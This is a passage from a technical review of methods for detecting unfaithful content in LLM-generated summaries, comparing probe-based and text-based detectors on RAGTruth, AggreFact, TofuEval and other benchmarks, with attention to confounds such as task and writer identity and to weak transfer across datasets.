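Xiong and colleagues report results for three sets of summaries: those in RAGTruth, those in AggreFact, and those in TofuEval, where models summarised meeting transcripts with a focus on a given topic. The table gives AUROC for detectors trained on the same kind of data, with RAGTruth's other tasks for comparison:

| Test data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.819 | 0.754 |
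| AggreFact | 0.833 | 0.829 |
| TofuEval | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| RAGTruth answers | 0.884 | 0.877 |
| RAGTruth business descriptions | 0.845 | 0.849 |

RAGLens's results on summaries are among the better ones for a detector that reads internal states. With Llama-2-7B, it had a balanced accuracy of 70% on RAGTruth summaries. Tamber and colleagues measured 79% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on summaries from the same corpus, although the two tests may not have used the same summaries.

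Part of RAGLens's RAGTruth score may also come from recognising which model wrote each summary. Its AUROC for Llama-2-7B is 0.881 in this comparison but 0.841 in a test limited to that model's own responses, which suggests that the comparison includes responses by several models. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a different classifier built on sparse features and reached only 0.62 on Llama-2-7B's own summaries.

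RAGLens did not transfer well from one set of summaries to another. With Llama-2-7B, a detector trained on AggreFact scored 0.612 on TofuEval, and one trained on TofuEval scored 0.616 on AggreFact. A detector trained on all of RAGTruth did much better, scoring 0.764 on TofuEval and 0.802 on AggreFact. Xiong and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the variety of tasks in RAGTruth.

The sparse autoencoder's own contribution to accuracy is less clear. The researchers got similar results when they applied the same selection and classifier to ordinary hidden states, as long as the classifier could use many values. Sparse features did better when the classifier could use only a few, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, feature values taken before the TopK step worked better than those taken after it, which suggests that TopK discards useful information. The main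 advantage of the sparse features is that people can inspect them.

### Errors that don't come from memory

The override explanation fits the goat's breed well. The model learned the breed in training, so replacing the passage with an unrelated one would probably change the prediction very little. LUMINA should therefore give the sentence a low source score.

A conflict between source and memory may also be fairly easy to detect. *RAGognizer* (2026), a model fine-tuned with a built-in hallucination detector, reached an AUROC of 0.94 when the supplied text contradicted its stored knowledge, but only 0.69 with no text supplied.

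But suppose the Eastmere article says that Councillor Reed proposed closing the bridge and Councillor Shaw opposed it, and the summary swaps their names. LUMINA's source score would be high for the wrong name as well as the right one, because the model would be unlikely to predict either if given an unrelated document. ReDeEP's copying heads would also find a close match for each name. Both names come from the article, so the model need not have used memory at all, and both detectors could easily miss the error.

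Dubanowska and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, a model attends poorly to the source, loses track of it or overrides it with stored knowledge. In the second, the model has the relevant information but attributes it to the wrong thing. A balance between source and memory describes the first kind much better than the second.

RAGLens doesn't depend on this balance, since its features can respond to anything that correlates with an error. But there is little evidence that it detects swaps. Llama-2-7B has a feature for swapped entities and invented details, and the example given for it is a summary that says an actor's castmates from a particular film knelt with him. The source doesn't mention those castmates, so the error is an addition rather than a swap.

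Sun, Yeh, Xiong and their colleagues do not report separate detection results for intrinsic and extrinsic errors. All three groups used RAGTruth, whose labels make roughly this distinction, so they could have calculated how many errors of each type their detectors caught.

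## How much of the reported accuracy holds for summaries alone and for new data?

The main RAGTruth scores for ReDeEP and LUMINA combine summaries, answers and business descriptions. A combined score can be high even if the detector can't distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

Suppose that a test contains 100 business descriptions, 80 of them faulty, and 100 summaries, 20 of them faulty. A simple rule flags every description and no summary. To find its AUROC, one compares each of the 100 faulty texts with each of the 100 sound ones and counts a tie as half:

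| Faulty text | Sound text | Pairs | Ranking by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Summary | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | Right |
| Summary | Description | 20 × 20 = 400 | Wrong |
| Description | Description | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| Summary | Summary | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | Tie |

The AUROC is (6,400 + 3,200/2)/10,000, or 0.80. Within either task, every text gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50.

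Some skill at ranking outputs within a task would barely raise the pooled AUROC. A detector that followed this rule but also ranked 60% of the same-task pairs correctly would have a pooled AUROC of (6,400 + 0.6 × 3,200)/10,000, or 0.83.

### A rule that looks only at the task

Dubanowska and colleagues tried this rule on RAGTruth, where business descriptions contain errors far more often than summaries or answers do. Their precision figures imply that the test set for Llama-2-7B has 123 faulty descriptions, 52 faulty answers and 51 faulty summaries, out of 150 each. They compared the rule with the pooled AUROCs that Sun and colleagues had published for ReDeEP and two kinds of probe:

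| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.712 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
| ReDeEP, token version | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 |
| ReDeEP, chunk version | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.708 for the rule on Llama-3-8B.)

ReDeEP's lead over the rule was at most 0.034, or 0.044 if the lower figure for Llama-3-8B is used. For all three models, its token version also scored lower on each task alone than on the three tasks combined. With Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.577 on summaries, 0.636 on answers and 0.395 on descriptions, where more often than not it gave sound texts a higher hallucination score than faulty ones.

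We can use these figures to work out where ReDeEP's 0.733 came from. About 73% of the pairs in that test set compare texts from different tasks. ReDeEP ranked about 80% of those pairs correctly, and the rule would get 79%. On pairs from the same task, ReDeEP was right only 55% of the time. So about 94% of its advantage over guessing came from pairs that mix tasks. A perfect detector would also rank those pairs correctly, by detecting hallucinations, but it would do well within each task too.

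Dubanowska and colleagues then checked whether the task can be identified from a model's hidden states. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON, which is full of brackets and field names. A linear probe on the last token's final-layer state distinguished these prompts from the others perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Any probe trained on the pooled data could therefore learn the rule. The result is less direct evidence about ReDeEP, which reduces the model's internal states to two scores before it ranks a response.

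Pooling tasks also makes text-only measures look more accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, scored RAGTruth responses by how much of their wording appears in the source in the same order. The AUROC was 0.792 for the three tasks pooled but 0.694 for summaries alone. They consider the pooled figure useful for a business that sends all three kinds of text to the same reviewers, because it would want the descriptions checked first. The pooled figure is a poor guide for someone checking only summaries.

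### Several writers in one test

*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results for each RAGTruth task separately, which removes the advantage of recognising the task. But each task's test set mixes responses from several models, so a detector can still score higher by recognising which model wrote a response.

The two shortcuts are stronger together. A detector given only the task and the writer would have an estimated AUROC of about 0.84, based on the error rates in the whole corpus.

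Sun and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism, and some later work still uses their pooled scores as a baseline. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.83 on RAGTruth, about 0.10 above the 0.733 of ReDeEP's token version. However, ReDeEP's score is for responses by Llama-2-7B alone, and the newer test covers responses by six models. The higher score may reflect a better detector, but knowing only the task and which model wrote the response would give about the same score.

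### Summaries by a single model

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors of their own on responses by one model at a time. One was a logistic regression and another a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A third used features from a sparse autoencoder. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | Summaries | Answers | Descriptions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
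| ReDeEP, token version | 0.577 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.749 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.618 | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.711 |
| Logistic regression | 0.638 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 0.641 | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.699 |

Logistic regression scored 0.795 on the pooled data but only 0.638 on summaries. In practice, scores this low mean many missed errors. At its chosen threshold, ReDeEP flagged 31 of the 150 summaries, 15 of which were faulty, and missed the other 36 faulty summaries.

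The ranking of the detectors on summaries is unreliable. With 51 faulty summaries and 99 sound ones, the 95% margin of error for an AUROC of 0.60 is about ±0.10. The test can't reliably distinguish 0.577 from 0.641, or from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers may also have underestimated the two best detectors, logistic regression and the random forest, whose AUROC on summaries equals their reported recall. That would happen if the researchers averaged the recall for faulty and sound summaries and computed the AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities. Using probabilities usually gives a higher AUROC, because it then also reflects how well a detector ranks summaries on the same side of its threshold.

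Another reason for caution is that most of these detectors read the state of a single token, usually the last one. If a summary goes wrong at the word "lorry" and continues for another 60 words, the error may be harder to detect from the last token. Xiong and colleagues got a clearly better result on summaries when they took each feature's highest value over the whole response.

Results varied for other models, with SAPLMA reaching 0.70 on summaries by Mistral-7B and 0.81 with Phi-3.5 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. RAGTruth contains no responses by Phi-3.5 Mini, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Logistic regression scored only 0.52 for Llama-3-8B. The paper reports 0.641 for the random forest on that model's summaries, but all four of the random forest's figures for Llama-3-8B are identical to those for Llama-2-7B, which looks like a copying error.

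The study is therefore strong evidence against treating a pooled score as the score for summaries alone. It is weaker evidence about how well the best possible probe would do on summaries, because it used few examples, older models and simple features.

### From one task to another

To test transfer, Dubanowska and colleagues trained each detector on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another. They kept the layers and settings that had worked best on the pooled data. The table gives AUROC on Llama-2-7B's summaries:

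| Detector | Trained on answers | Trained on descriptions | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.533 | 0.446 | 0.601 |
| Random forest | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.518 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.564 |
| SAPLMA | 0.567 | 0.559 | 0.566 |

Detectors trained on other tasks performed close to chance on summaries. Under these settings, most of them weren't much better when trained on summaries, so there was little performance to lose by training on a different task. SAPLMA did equally well whichever task it was trained on. Only logistic regression did clearly worse when trained on other tasks, and the margin of error for that difference is wide.

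Detectors trained on summaries scored 0.48 to 0.53 when tested on answers and 0.50 to 0.65 on descriptions. SAPLMA's 0.65 on descriptions was the only result well above 0.60 in the cross-task test for Llama-2-7B.

CH-Wang and colleagues had found a smaller drop on summaries, but they had more labelled examples and used the internal states of every token in the summary.

### From one dataset to another

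The second transfer test used SQuAD, a set of questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each model answered the questions with the passage in its input, and Llama-3-70B judged the answers against reference answers written by people. The errors are open-book, as in RAGTruth, but the answers are short.

Detectors trained on SQuAD itself worked moderately well there. For Llama-2-7B, logistic regression reached 0.686, the sparse-autoencoder classifier 0.668 and the random forest 0.658. ReDeEP scored 0.516. After training on RAGTruth's summaries, the detectors had these AUROCs on SQuAD:

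| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth summaries, tested on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD, tested on RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.542 | 0.492 |
| Random forest | 0.505 | 0.499 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA | 0.558 | – |

The sparse-autoencoder classifier trained on SQuAD flagged every summary in RAGTruth. The best result on summaries after training on SQuAD was 0.559, from logistic regression on Llama-3-8B. Training on all of RAGTruth and testing on SQuAD also worked poorly, with scores between 0.485 and 0.552.

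This is a large drop for the three detectors that had scored well over 0.60 within SQuAD. But the two datasets differ in several ways. People labelled RAGTruth, counting any unsupported span as an error, while a model labelled SQuAD, counting wrong answers. The texts also differ greatly in length. The test shows that these detectors fail when the data changes this much, but a change from one news site to another could lower their scores much less.

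Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether ReDeEP's tuned settings transfer between RAGTruth and Dolly, another set of responses to supplied text, using Llama-3-8B. On Dolly, the AUROC fell from 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly to 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the pooled AUROC fell only from 0.754 to 0.723 with Dolly's settings. If the pooled score depends mainly on recognising the task, the second drop should be small.

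### Is poor transfer a weakness of hidden states?

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that current methods based on model internals are unlikely to work on unseen data. The *RAGScope* experiments suggest that the problem is wider. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on features of the text alone, such as its length, its word overlap with the source text and the share of its numbers that also appear there. They used HaluBench, which has 14,900 question-answering examples from six sources.

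The detector's AUROC was 0.879 when the training and test examples came from the same mixture of sources, but it averaged 0.466 when Liu and colleagues trained on five sources and tested on the sixth. On the questions from RAGTruth it was 0.218, which means the detector usually rated sound answers as more likely to be faulty than the answers that were. It had learned relations between length, overlap and errors that were reversed in the new data.

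A measure that needed no training did better. This was the share of a response's content words that don't appear in the source, and its AUROC averaged 0.644 over the six sources and was 0.702 on RAGTruth's questions. A few labels from the new source also helped. A detector trained on just 50 of them averaged 0.665, and one trained on 200 averaged 0.685.

None of these examples are summaries, but the lesson probably applies to summaries too. A classifier trained on one narrow dataset can learn patterns specific to that dataset, whether it reads hidden states or words. Poor transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD is therefore not good evidence that hidden states lack a general sign of unfaithfulness, but it does mean that a high score within one dataset is no evidence of such a sign.

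Transfer between sets of summaries may also be easier. Xiong and colleagues' detector transferred fairly well from RAGTruth to TofuEval and AggreFact, but poorly between TofuEval and AggreFact. It may have succeeded partly by recognising who wrote the summaries, but the result still makes it hard to claim that transfer is impossible.

### Sixteen detectors on the same summaries

Detectors are difficult to compare across papers because each paper uses its own models, prompts and labels. *OpenHalDet* tests 16 detectors with the same procedure on 17 datasets and four open models. For summarisation, each model wrote one-sentence summaries of XSum articles. *OpenHalDet* used 60% of the summaries to train the detectors that need training and 20% for testing, which was 200 summaries for the smallest model.

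GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses. It was told to accept a response that agreed with a reference answer, here the BBC's own introduction, and to mark a response as hallucinated if it made up facts. This is a questionable way to label faithfulness, because a summary could pass by repeating a detail that appears only in the introduction, and a faithful summary about another part of the article could fail. The benchmark's developers describe the labels as a consistent, scalable standard, not as human-certified judgments.

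The table gives AUROC for seven of the detectors. PRISM, MIND and SAPLMA are small networks trained on hidden states. PRISM gets its states using a guiding prompt, and MIND combines the last token's state with the average over the summary.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.677 | 0.624 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
| MIND | 0.618 | 0.594 | 0.674 | 0.661 |
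| SAPLMA | 0.666 | 0.566 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.616 |
| Perplexity | 0.644 | 0.579 | 0.553 | 0.541 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.521 | 0.561 | 0.523 | 0.520 |

SelfCheckGPT has the model write five more summaries. An entailment model then estimates how likely each one is to contradict the first summary. For a one-sentence summary, the score is the average of these estimates. If the first Eastmere summary gives a lorry as the cause and the five estimates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.44. In self-evaluation, the model receives the original prompt and its summary, and grades the summary as correct or incorrect.

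The best of the trained detectors had a small advantage on average. Across the four models, PRISM averaged 0.66, MIND 0.64, SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT 0.63, and self-evaluation 0.61. But SelfCheckGPT, which reads no hidden states and needs no labelled summaries, had the highest single score, 0.70. The differences are also uncertain. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 95% intervals for SelfCheckGPT (0.63 to 0.77) and PRISM (0.55 to 0.70) overlap.

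On summaries, detectors that read internal states did about as well as those that don't. They averaged 0.58, compared with 0.58 for detectors that use only the model's written output and 0.56 for those that use its token probabilities. Some internal-state detectors scored lower. EigenScore, which measures how much hidden states vary across several samples, averaged 0.52. HaloScope and CCS, which learn from hidden states with little or no direct use of labels, averaged 0.53.

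Even these low figures are slightly too high, because the benchmark sets the direction of each detector's score on the test set, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. On 200 summaries, half of them faulty, a detector with no predictive power would average about 0.53. Semantic entropy did no better, which fits the expectation that it would mistake differences in which details the summaries include for uncertainty.

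The same detectors did much better on other tasks. SAPLMA averaged 0.78 over the question-answering datasets and 0.89 when models had to choose and call a software tool. For three of the four models, the internal-state detectors' group average was lower on summarisation than on any other type of task. The doubtful labels may account for some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because so many methods show the same gap on RAGTruth.

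Speed is a better argument for the trained probes. On four datasets from other tasks, checking 100 responses took about 5 seconds with PRISM or SAPLMA and 441 seconds with SelfCheckGPT, mainly because SelfCheckGPT uses extra samples.

The benchmark doesn't include a dedicated checker that compares the summary with the article, such as MiniCheck, so it can't show whether hidden states provide information beyond the text. It also trains and tests each detector on the same dataset, so it doesn't measure how well detectors work on other datasets.

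### What a fair test of a summary detector needs

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they count as a hallucination, then compare any new detector with naive rules and simple linear probes. They also recommend tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, and checking whether it can locate the error. CH-Wang and colleagues had already checked whether detectors could locate errors in their own annotated summaries.

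For summaries, a hallucination has to be defined as a claim the source doesn't support, with true additions labelled separately. The errors should be ones that models make on their own, and people should check the test labels against the article. Labels based on similarity to a reference can be badly misleading. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the performance of some established detectors fell by up to 45.9% when it replaced labels based on ROUGE with those from a language-model judge, which agreed better with people.

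The same paper found that rules based on response length could rival complex detectors. A fair test should therefore report how well length, span position and average token probability perform by themselves. Because knowing which summariser wrote a summary is such a strong clue in RAGTruth, the test should also give results for each summariser separately. These can safely be averaged, unlike a single AUROC computed over all the summaries, which would mix the summarisers together.

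Another useful control is to remove the source article, as Chundru and Biswas did with their text-based checker. For a probe, this would mean recomputing the hidden states without the article. If the scores hardly changed, the probe would be responding to something other than the relation between the summary and its source.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend checking whether a detector is logically consistent, so that adding "not" to a claim reverses its verdict. This check is right for truth but needs adapting for faithfulness, because a claim and its negation can both be unsupported. The Eastmere article doesn't mention a lorry, so a good detector should flag both "a lorry damaged the bridge" and "no lorry damaged the bridge". One version should pass and the other fail only when the article settles the matter, as it does with the month of the repairs.

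To show that hidden states are worth using, a test must include a strong text-based checker that was given the same labelled summaries and their sources. All summaries of one article should be in the same set, either training or test, as Liu and colleagues arranged for RAGTruth. Researchers should fix the layer, threshold and score direction before they look at the test set. They should then repeat the test with the same settings on articles from another publication and on a summariser whose output was not used to develop the detector.

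The test also has to be large enough. At the error rate in Llama-2-7B's test summaries, reducing the margin of error from 0.10 to 0.03 would take about 1,600 summaries instead of 150. Comparing two detectors takes fewer summaries if both are tested on the same ones, because the mix of easy and hard cases is then the same for both.

Finally, evaluations should report results separately for intrinsic and extrinsic errors, though the evidence on whether this matters is divided. CH-Wang and colleagues found extrinsic errors easier to detect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on TRIVIA+, a new benchmark of responses to retrieved text, and most of them caught claims that contradicted the source about as often as claims the source never mentioned. Neither result settles the question for summaries by current models.

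## Must the detector read the model that wrote the summary?

Most of the detectors described so far read the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, so they can't check summaries from a model like GPT-5, whose weights are private. An observer model avoids this problem. This second language model has open weights and reads the source and the finished summary, and a probe on its hidden states estimates whether the summary is faithful. The same probe can check text from several models, so a business could switch summarisers without training a new detector.

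CH-Wang and colleagues had already found that probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B could detect hallucinations in Llama-2-13B's text about as well as probes on Llama-2-13B itself. But all three models belong to one family, and a practical observer has to work on text from unrelated models.

An observer probe receives the same information as a text-based checker such as MiniCheck, the source and the summary. MiniCheck is also a neural network with hidden states, but its users see only its verdict. An observer is a general-purpose language model, which researchers leave unchanged while they train a small classifier on one of its layers. Because the observer has no record of how the summary was generated, any advantage over a text-based checker must come from the model's size and training, or from a better way of reading out what it computes.

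### Invented details in news summaries

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used Google's open Gemma 2 models as observers. They took 1,000 examples each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and had a GPT-4.1 model replace one sentence of each existing summary. Some replacements could use only information from the article, and others had to contain a made-up detail. They gave the observer the article followed by the new text, and applied a linear probe to its hidden state at the last full stop.

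The probe's F1 was 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum. Lookback Lens, applied to the observer's attention, scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower, and measures of word overlap scored about 0.15 lower.

These scores are weak evidence about the errors that summarisers make on their own, because the model was told to invent details and may have chosen conspicuous ones. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns could inflate the results. The same model wrote the faithful and unfaithful sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by telling a person's writing from a model's, as a detector can on HaluEval. The probe also worked when trained on one news dataset and tested on the other, which shows that it can handle a change in the style of the articles, but the errors in both datasets came from the same instructions.

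They also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories, to test for contradictions that the wording doesn't give away. In one type of story, a man is bald in the first sentence and goes for a haircut in the last. On these stories, the probe's F1 was 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version, while word overlap scored 0.66. Flagging every ending would score 0.67 if half of them are contradictory. The paper describes its subject as intrinsic errors, but its instructions for the news summaries asked for details missing from the article, which are extrinsic errors. The results therefore suggest, as CH-Wang and colleagues' did, that additions are easier to detect than contradictions.

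To find out whether the direction that the probe had learned affects what a model writes, O'Neill and colleagues added it to the hidden state of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at the start of a summary:

h_new = h + α·w/‖w‖,

where w is the probe's list of weights and α sets the strength and sign of the change. With α at +60, GPT-4.1 found hallucinations in 86% of the summaries, and the repetition rate was below 5%. With α at −60, hallucinations fell to 35%, but the repetition rate rose to 84%.

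Making a model repeat phrases is a poor way to prevent unsupported claims, because it just leaves the model few opportunities to make them. The repetition also suggests that the direction may partly represent whether material is new or repeated. Among a million passages of unrelated text, those with the lowest probe scores were consistently repetitive. A probe for novelty would do well on invented details, because they don't repeat anything in the article. But it could miss a summary that swaps two councillors' names, and it might flag a good paraphrase.

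### Small observers

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* tested seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its detector uses eighteen kinds of measurement instead of reading the hidden states directly. These include how much attention each of the observer's heads gives to the source, how widely that attention spreads, and how large the output of each feed-forward network is. One is the score from HHEM, Vectara's text-based checker, so the detector doesn't rely on internal states alone. Four classifiers use these measurements, and a fifth combines their outputs.

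On RAGTruth, with all three tasks pooled, the best AUROC for each observer was between 0.814 and 0.837. The smallest observer reached 0.825, higher than four of the larger ones. The paper concludes that task difficulty limits accuracy more than observer size does. But a detector that used only the identity of the task and the writer would do about as well, and even a very small observer could probably recognise both. The paper's breakdown by writer can't rule this out, because its version of the data was missing the writers' names and the groups of 377 responses were artificial.

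The paper gives no separate AUROC for summaries. There is also reason to expect poor results on them, because the researchers cut each source to 1,200 characters during training, which is roughly 200 words and shorter than most news articles. When a summary drew on the rest of an article, the classifier had to learn from an observer whose input lacked the evidence.

In the study, attention to the source best separated faithful from unfaithful summaries at layer 5 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 18 of 28 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and layer 19 of 42 in the largest Gemma 2. Someone who switches to a different observer model would therefore have to search for the best layer again.

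The detector's balanced accuracy was 67% to 70% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten test sets it was not trained on. A version of MiniCheck reached 75%. The researchers attribute this gap to the shortened sources, because the test documents averaged about 3,000 characters.

### A probe that averages over the response

Rathmayr and colleagues give the clearest results for summaries written by other models. Their observers were Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Qwen2.5, the same four open models as in the earlier comparison of training labels. They trained each probe on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. The observer reads the source, the question or instruction, and the response in one pass, without generating any text. On a fast graphics processor, this took 60 milliseconds per response with the smallest observer and 198 with the largest.

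The method takes the hidden states of the response's tokens at one layer and averages them:

h = (1/T) Σ h_t,

where T is the number of tokens in the response. It leaves out the states of the source's tokens, because those are the same for a faithful and an unfaithful summary of one article. It then rescales and compresses the average before applying a linear probe:

z = (h − m)/s, x = Wz, p = σ(w·x + b).

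Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each entry of h in the training data, and the division is entry by entry. The matrix W reduces z to 512 numbers and is chosen by principal component analysis to preserve as much of the variation between training responses as possible. All the steps before σ are linear, so the detector still amounts to one weighted sum of the entries in h.

The compression limits how closely the probe can fit its training examples. For the largest observer, h has 5,120 entries, so an uncompressed probe fits 5,120 weights to 15,090 labels. That probe ranked its training examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9995, but did much worse than the compressed probe on new responses. Compression reduced the gap between training and test scores to about 0.01. Penalising large weights more heavily worked at least as well as compression, with test scores of 0.886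 to 0.900 across the four observers, so any effective limit on the probe seems to help.

The researchers also compared places to read the hidden state, using cross-validation on 5,000 training responses:

| What the probe reads | AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|
| Average over the response, middle layer | 0.733–0.803 |
| Average over the response, final layer | 0.668–0.736 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.632–0.703 |
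| Last token before the response | 0.522–0.524 |

At every layer tested, averaging across tokens worked better than reading a single token. This fits the earlier concern that an error in the middle of a summary may be hard to detect from the summary's last token. The near-chance result in the last row is expected, because the observer has nothing to check before the response begins.

### Results on summaries

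The table gives AUROC for each RAGTruth task, using the larger of two versions of LettuceDetect:

| Detector | Summaries | Answers | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, range over four observers | 0.770–0.838 | 0.858–0.870 | 0.861–0.880 |
| Probe, 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.880 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.746 | 0.855 | 0.897 |

Summarisation was the hardest task for every observer, but it was also the one where the probes clearly beat LettuceDetect. Both methods were trained on RAGTruth's human labels, so this comparison is fairer than most. Length can't explain the result, since ranking summaries by length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.515.

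The comparison doesn't show that hidden states are better than text, because the largest observer has about 35 times as many parameters as LettuceDetect. A text-based checker of the same size, trained on the same labels, might do as well or better. Rathmayr and colleagues cite two detectors that other researchers made by fine-tuning whole language models. Their F1 scores on the three tasks together were 0.818 and 0.839, compared with 0.763 for the best probe alone.

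On HaluEval's summaries, the same probes scored only 0.643 to 0.704 without further training. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on its question-answering examples, but that may partly reflect length. In RAGTruth, longer answers are more often faulty, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.712. HaluEval's wrong answers also tend to be longer than its right ones, so a probe that had learned to associate length with errors could do well on both sets of answers.

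The researchers also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response lacked support in the source, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. With the tasks pooled, these scores had AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes. For every observer, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher. This suggests that a model's hidden states can contain usable information about whether a response is supported that its direct answer doesn't convey.

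The size of the gap is less informative, because the probes had learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the observers had an instruction but no examples. The researchers wrote one prompt and didn't adapt it to any model. Llama 3.1's score of 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt suited it badly. Tamber and colleagues showed that a larger judge with a better prompt can do well on RAGTruth's summaries.

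### Why are these scores higher than earlier ones?

The best probes that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B's own states had an AUROC of about 0.64 on its summaries, compared with 0.838 for an observer model in the other study. But the two studies differ in several other ways, so the difference in AUROC alone doesn't show that an observer's states are better than Llama's own for detecting hallucinations in Llama's summaries.

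Averaging over tokens probably explains some of the gap. In the comparison above, it raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.12 when each method used its best layer. The amount of training data may matter too, since the observer probes had 15,090 training responses, whereas a probe for one RAGTruth writer has at most about 2,500. The observers are also newer than Llama-2-7B, and some are larger.

The mixture of writers could be just as important. Llama-2-7B wrote all the summaries in the earlier test, while Rathmayr and colleagues pooled summaries by six models with very different error rates. Across RAGTruth as a whole, ranking summaries only by their writer's error rate gives an AUROC of 0.78. About 13% of the pairs in that calculation compare two summaries by the same writer. If a detector recognised the writers and also ranked 64% of the same-writer pairs correctly, its AUROC would be

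0.71 + 0.13 × 0.64 ≈ 0.79,

where 0.71 is the share of all pairs that the writer's error rate alone ranks correctly. A detector no better than the earlier probes within each writer's summaries could therefore fall within the observers' range of 0.770 to 0.838.

Both studies report a score for Llama-2-7B's 450 test responses with the tasks pooled, which allows a closer comparison. The observer probe reached 0.842, and Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression reached 0.795. The difference is 0.05, much less than the 0.20 between the two scores for summaries. Averaging, more data or a better reader may still give the observer probe a real advantage, but the smaller difference suggests that much of the gap for summaries comes from mixing writers.

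Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether their probe has to be trained on a particular writer's responses to work on them. When they left one of the six writers out of training and tested the probe on that writer's responses, the average AUROC changed by less than 0.01, and they estimated that the loss was probably no more than about 0.02. This is good evidence that an observer probe can check a new summariser, at least one from the same period. It doesn't show how much the probe's pooled score gains from recognising the writers, because the test measured how well the probe ranked each writer's responses separately.

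Nobody has trained the same kind of probe on both the internal states of the model that wrote a summary and those of an observer model, using the same summaries and labels from RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues list the lack of this comparison among the limits of their study, and point out that the comparison is impossible for the two OpenAI models in the corpus.

### What a flag means when errors are rare

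Suppose that a detector catches 75% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 25% of sound ones. If the scores in each group follow normal distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, close to the best observer's result on summaries. The table shows what would happen with 2,000 summaries at two base rates:

| | 35% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 700 | 200 |
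| Faulty summaries flagged | 525 | 150 |
| Sound summaries flagged | 325 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 25% |
| Faulty share of unflagged summaries | 15% | 4% |

The detector is equally good at separating faulty from sound summaries in both columns, and its AUROC is the same. But at the lower base rate, three out of four flags are false alarms, simply because there are so many more sound summaries to flag by mistake. In general, if p is the base rate, r the share of faulty summaries that the detector catches and f the share of sound ones that it flags, then its precision is

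p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

The F1 score falls from 0.68 to 0.38. Rathmayr and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. About 35% of all their test responses were faulty, compared with 9% of GPT-4's and 10% of GPT-3.5's. On those two models' responses, the probe's F1 was about 0.40, although its AUROC was above 0.81. These figures combine all three tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to summaries.

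The detector in the example could still be useful at a 10% base rate. Someone who read only the flagged summaries would check 600 out of 2,000 and find 150 of the 200 faulty ones. But the detector would be a poor basis for rejecting summaries automatically. A higher threshold would make each flag more reliable but miss more errors, and the right threshold depends on the summariser. One chosen on RAGTruth, where two-fifths of the summaries by some models are faulty, would be too low for a summariser that makes fewer errors.

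### What do hidden states add?

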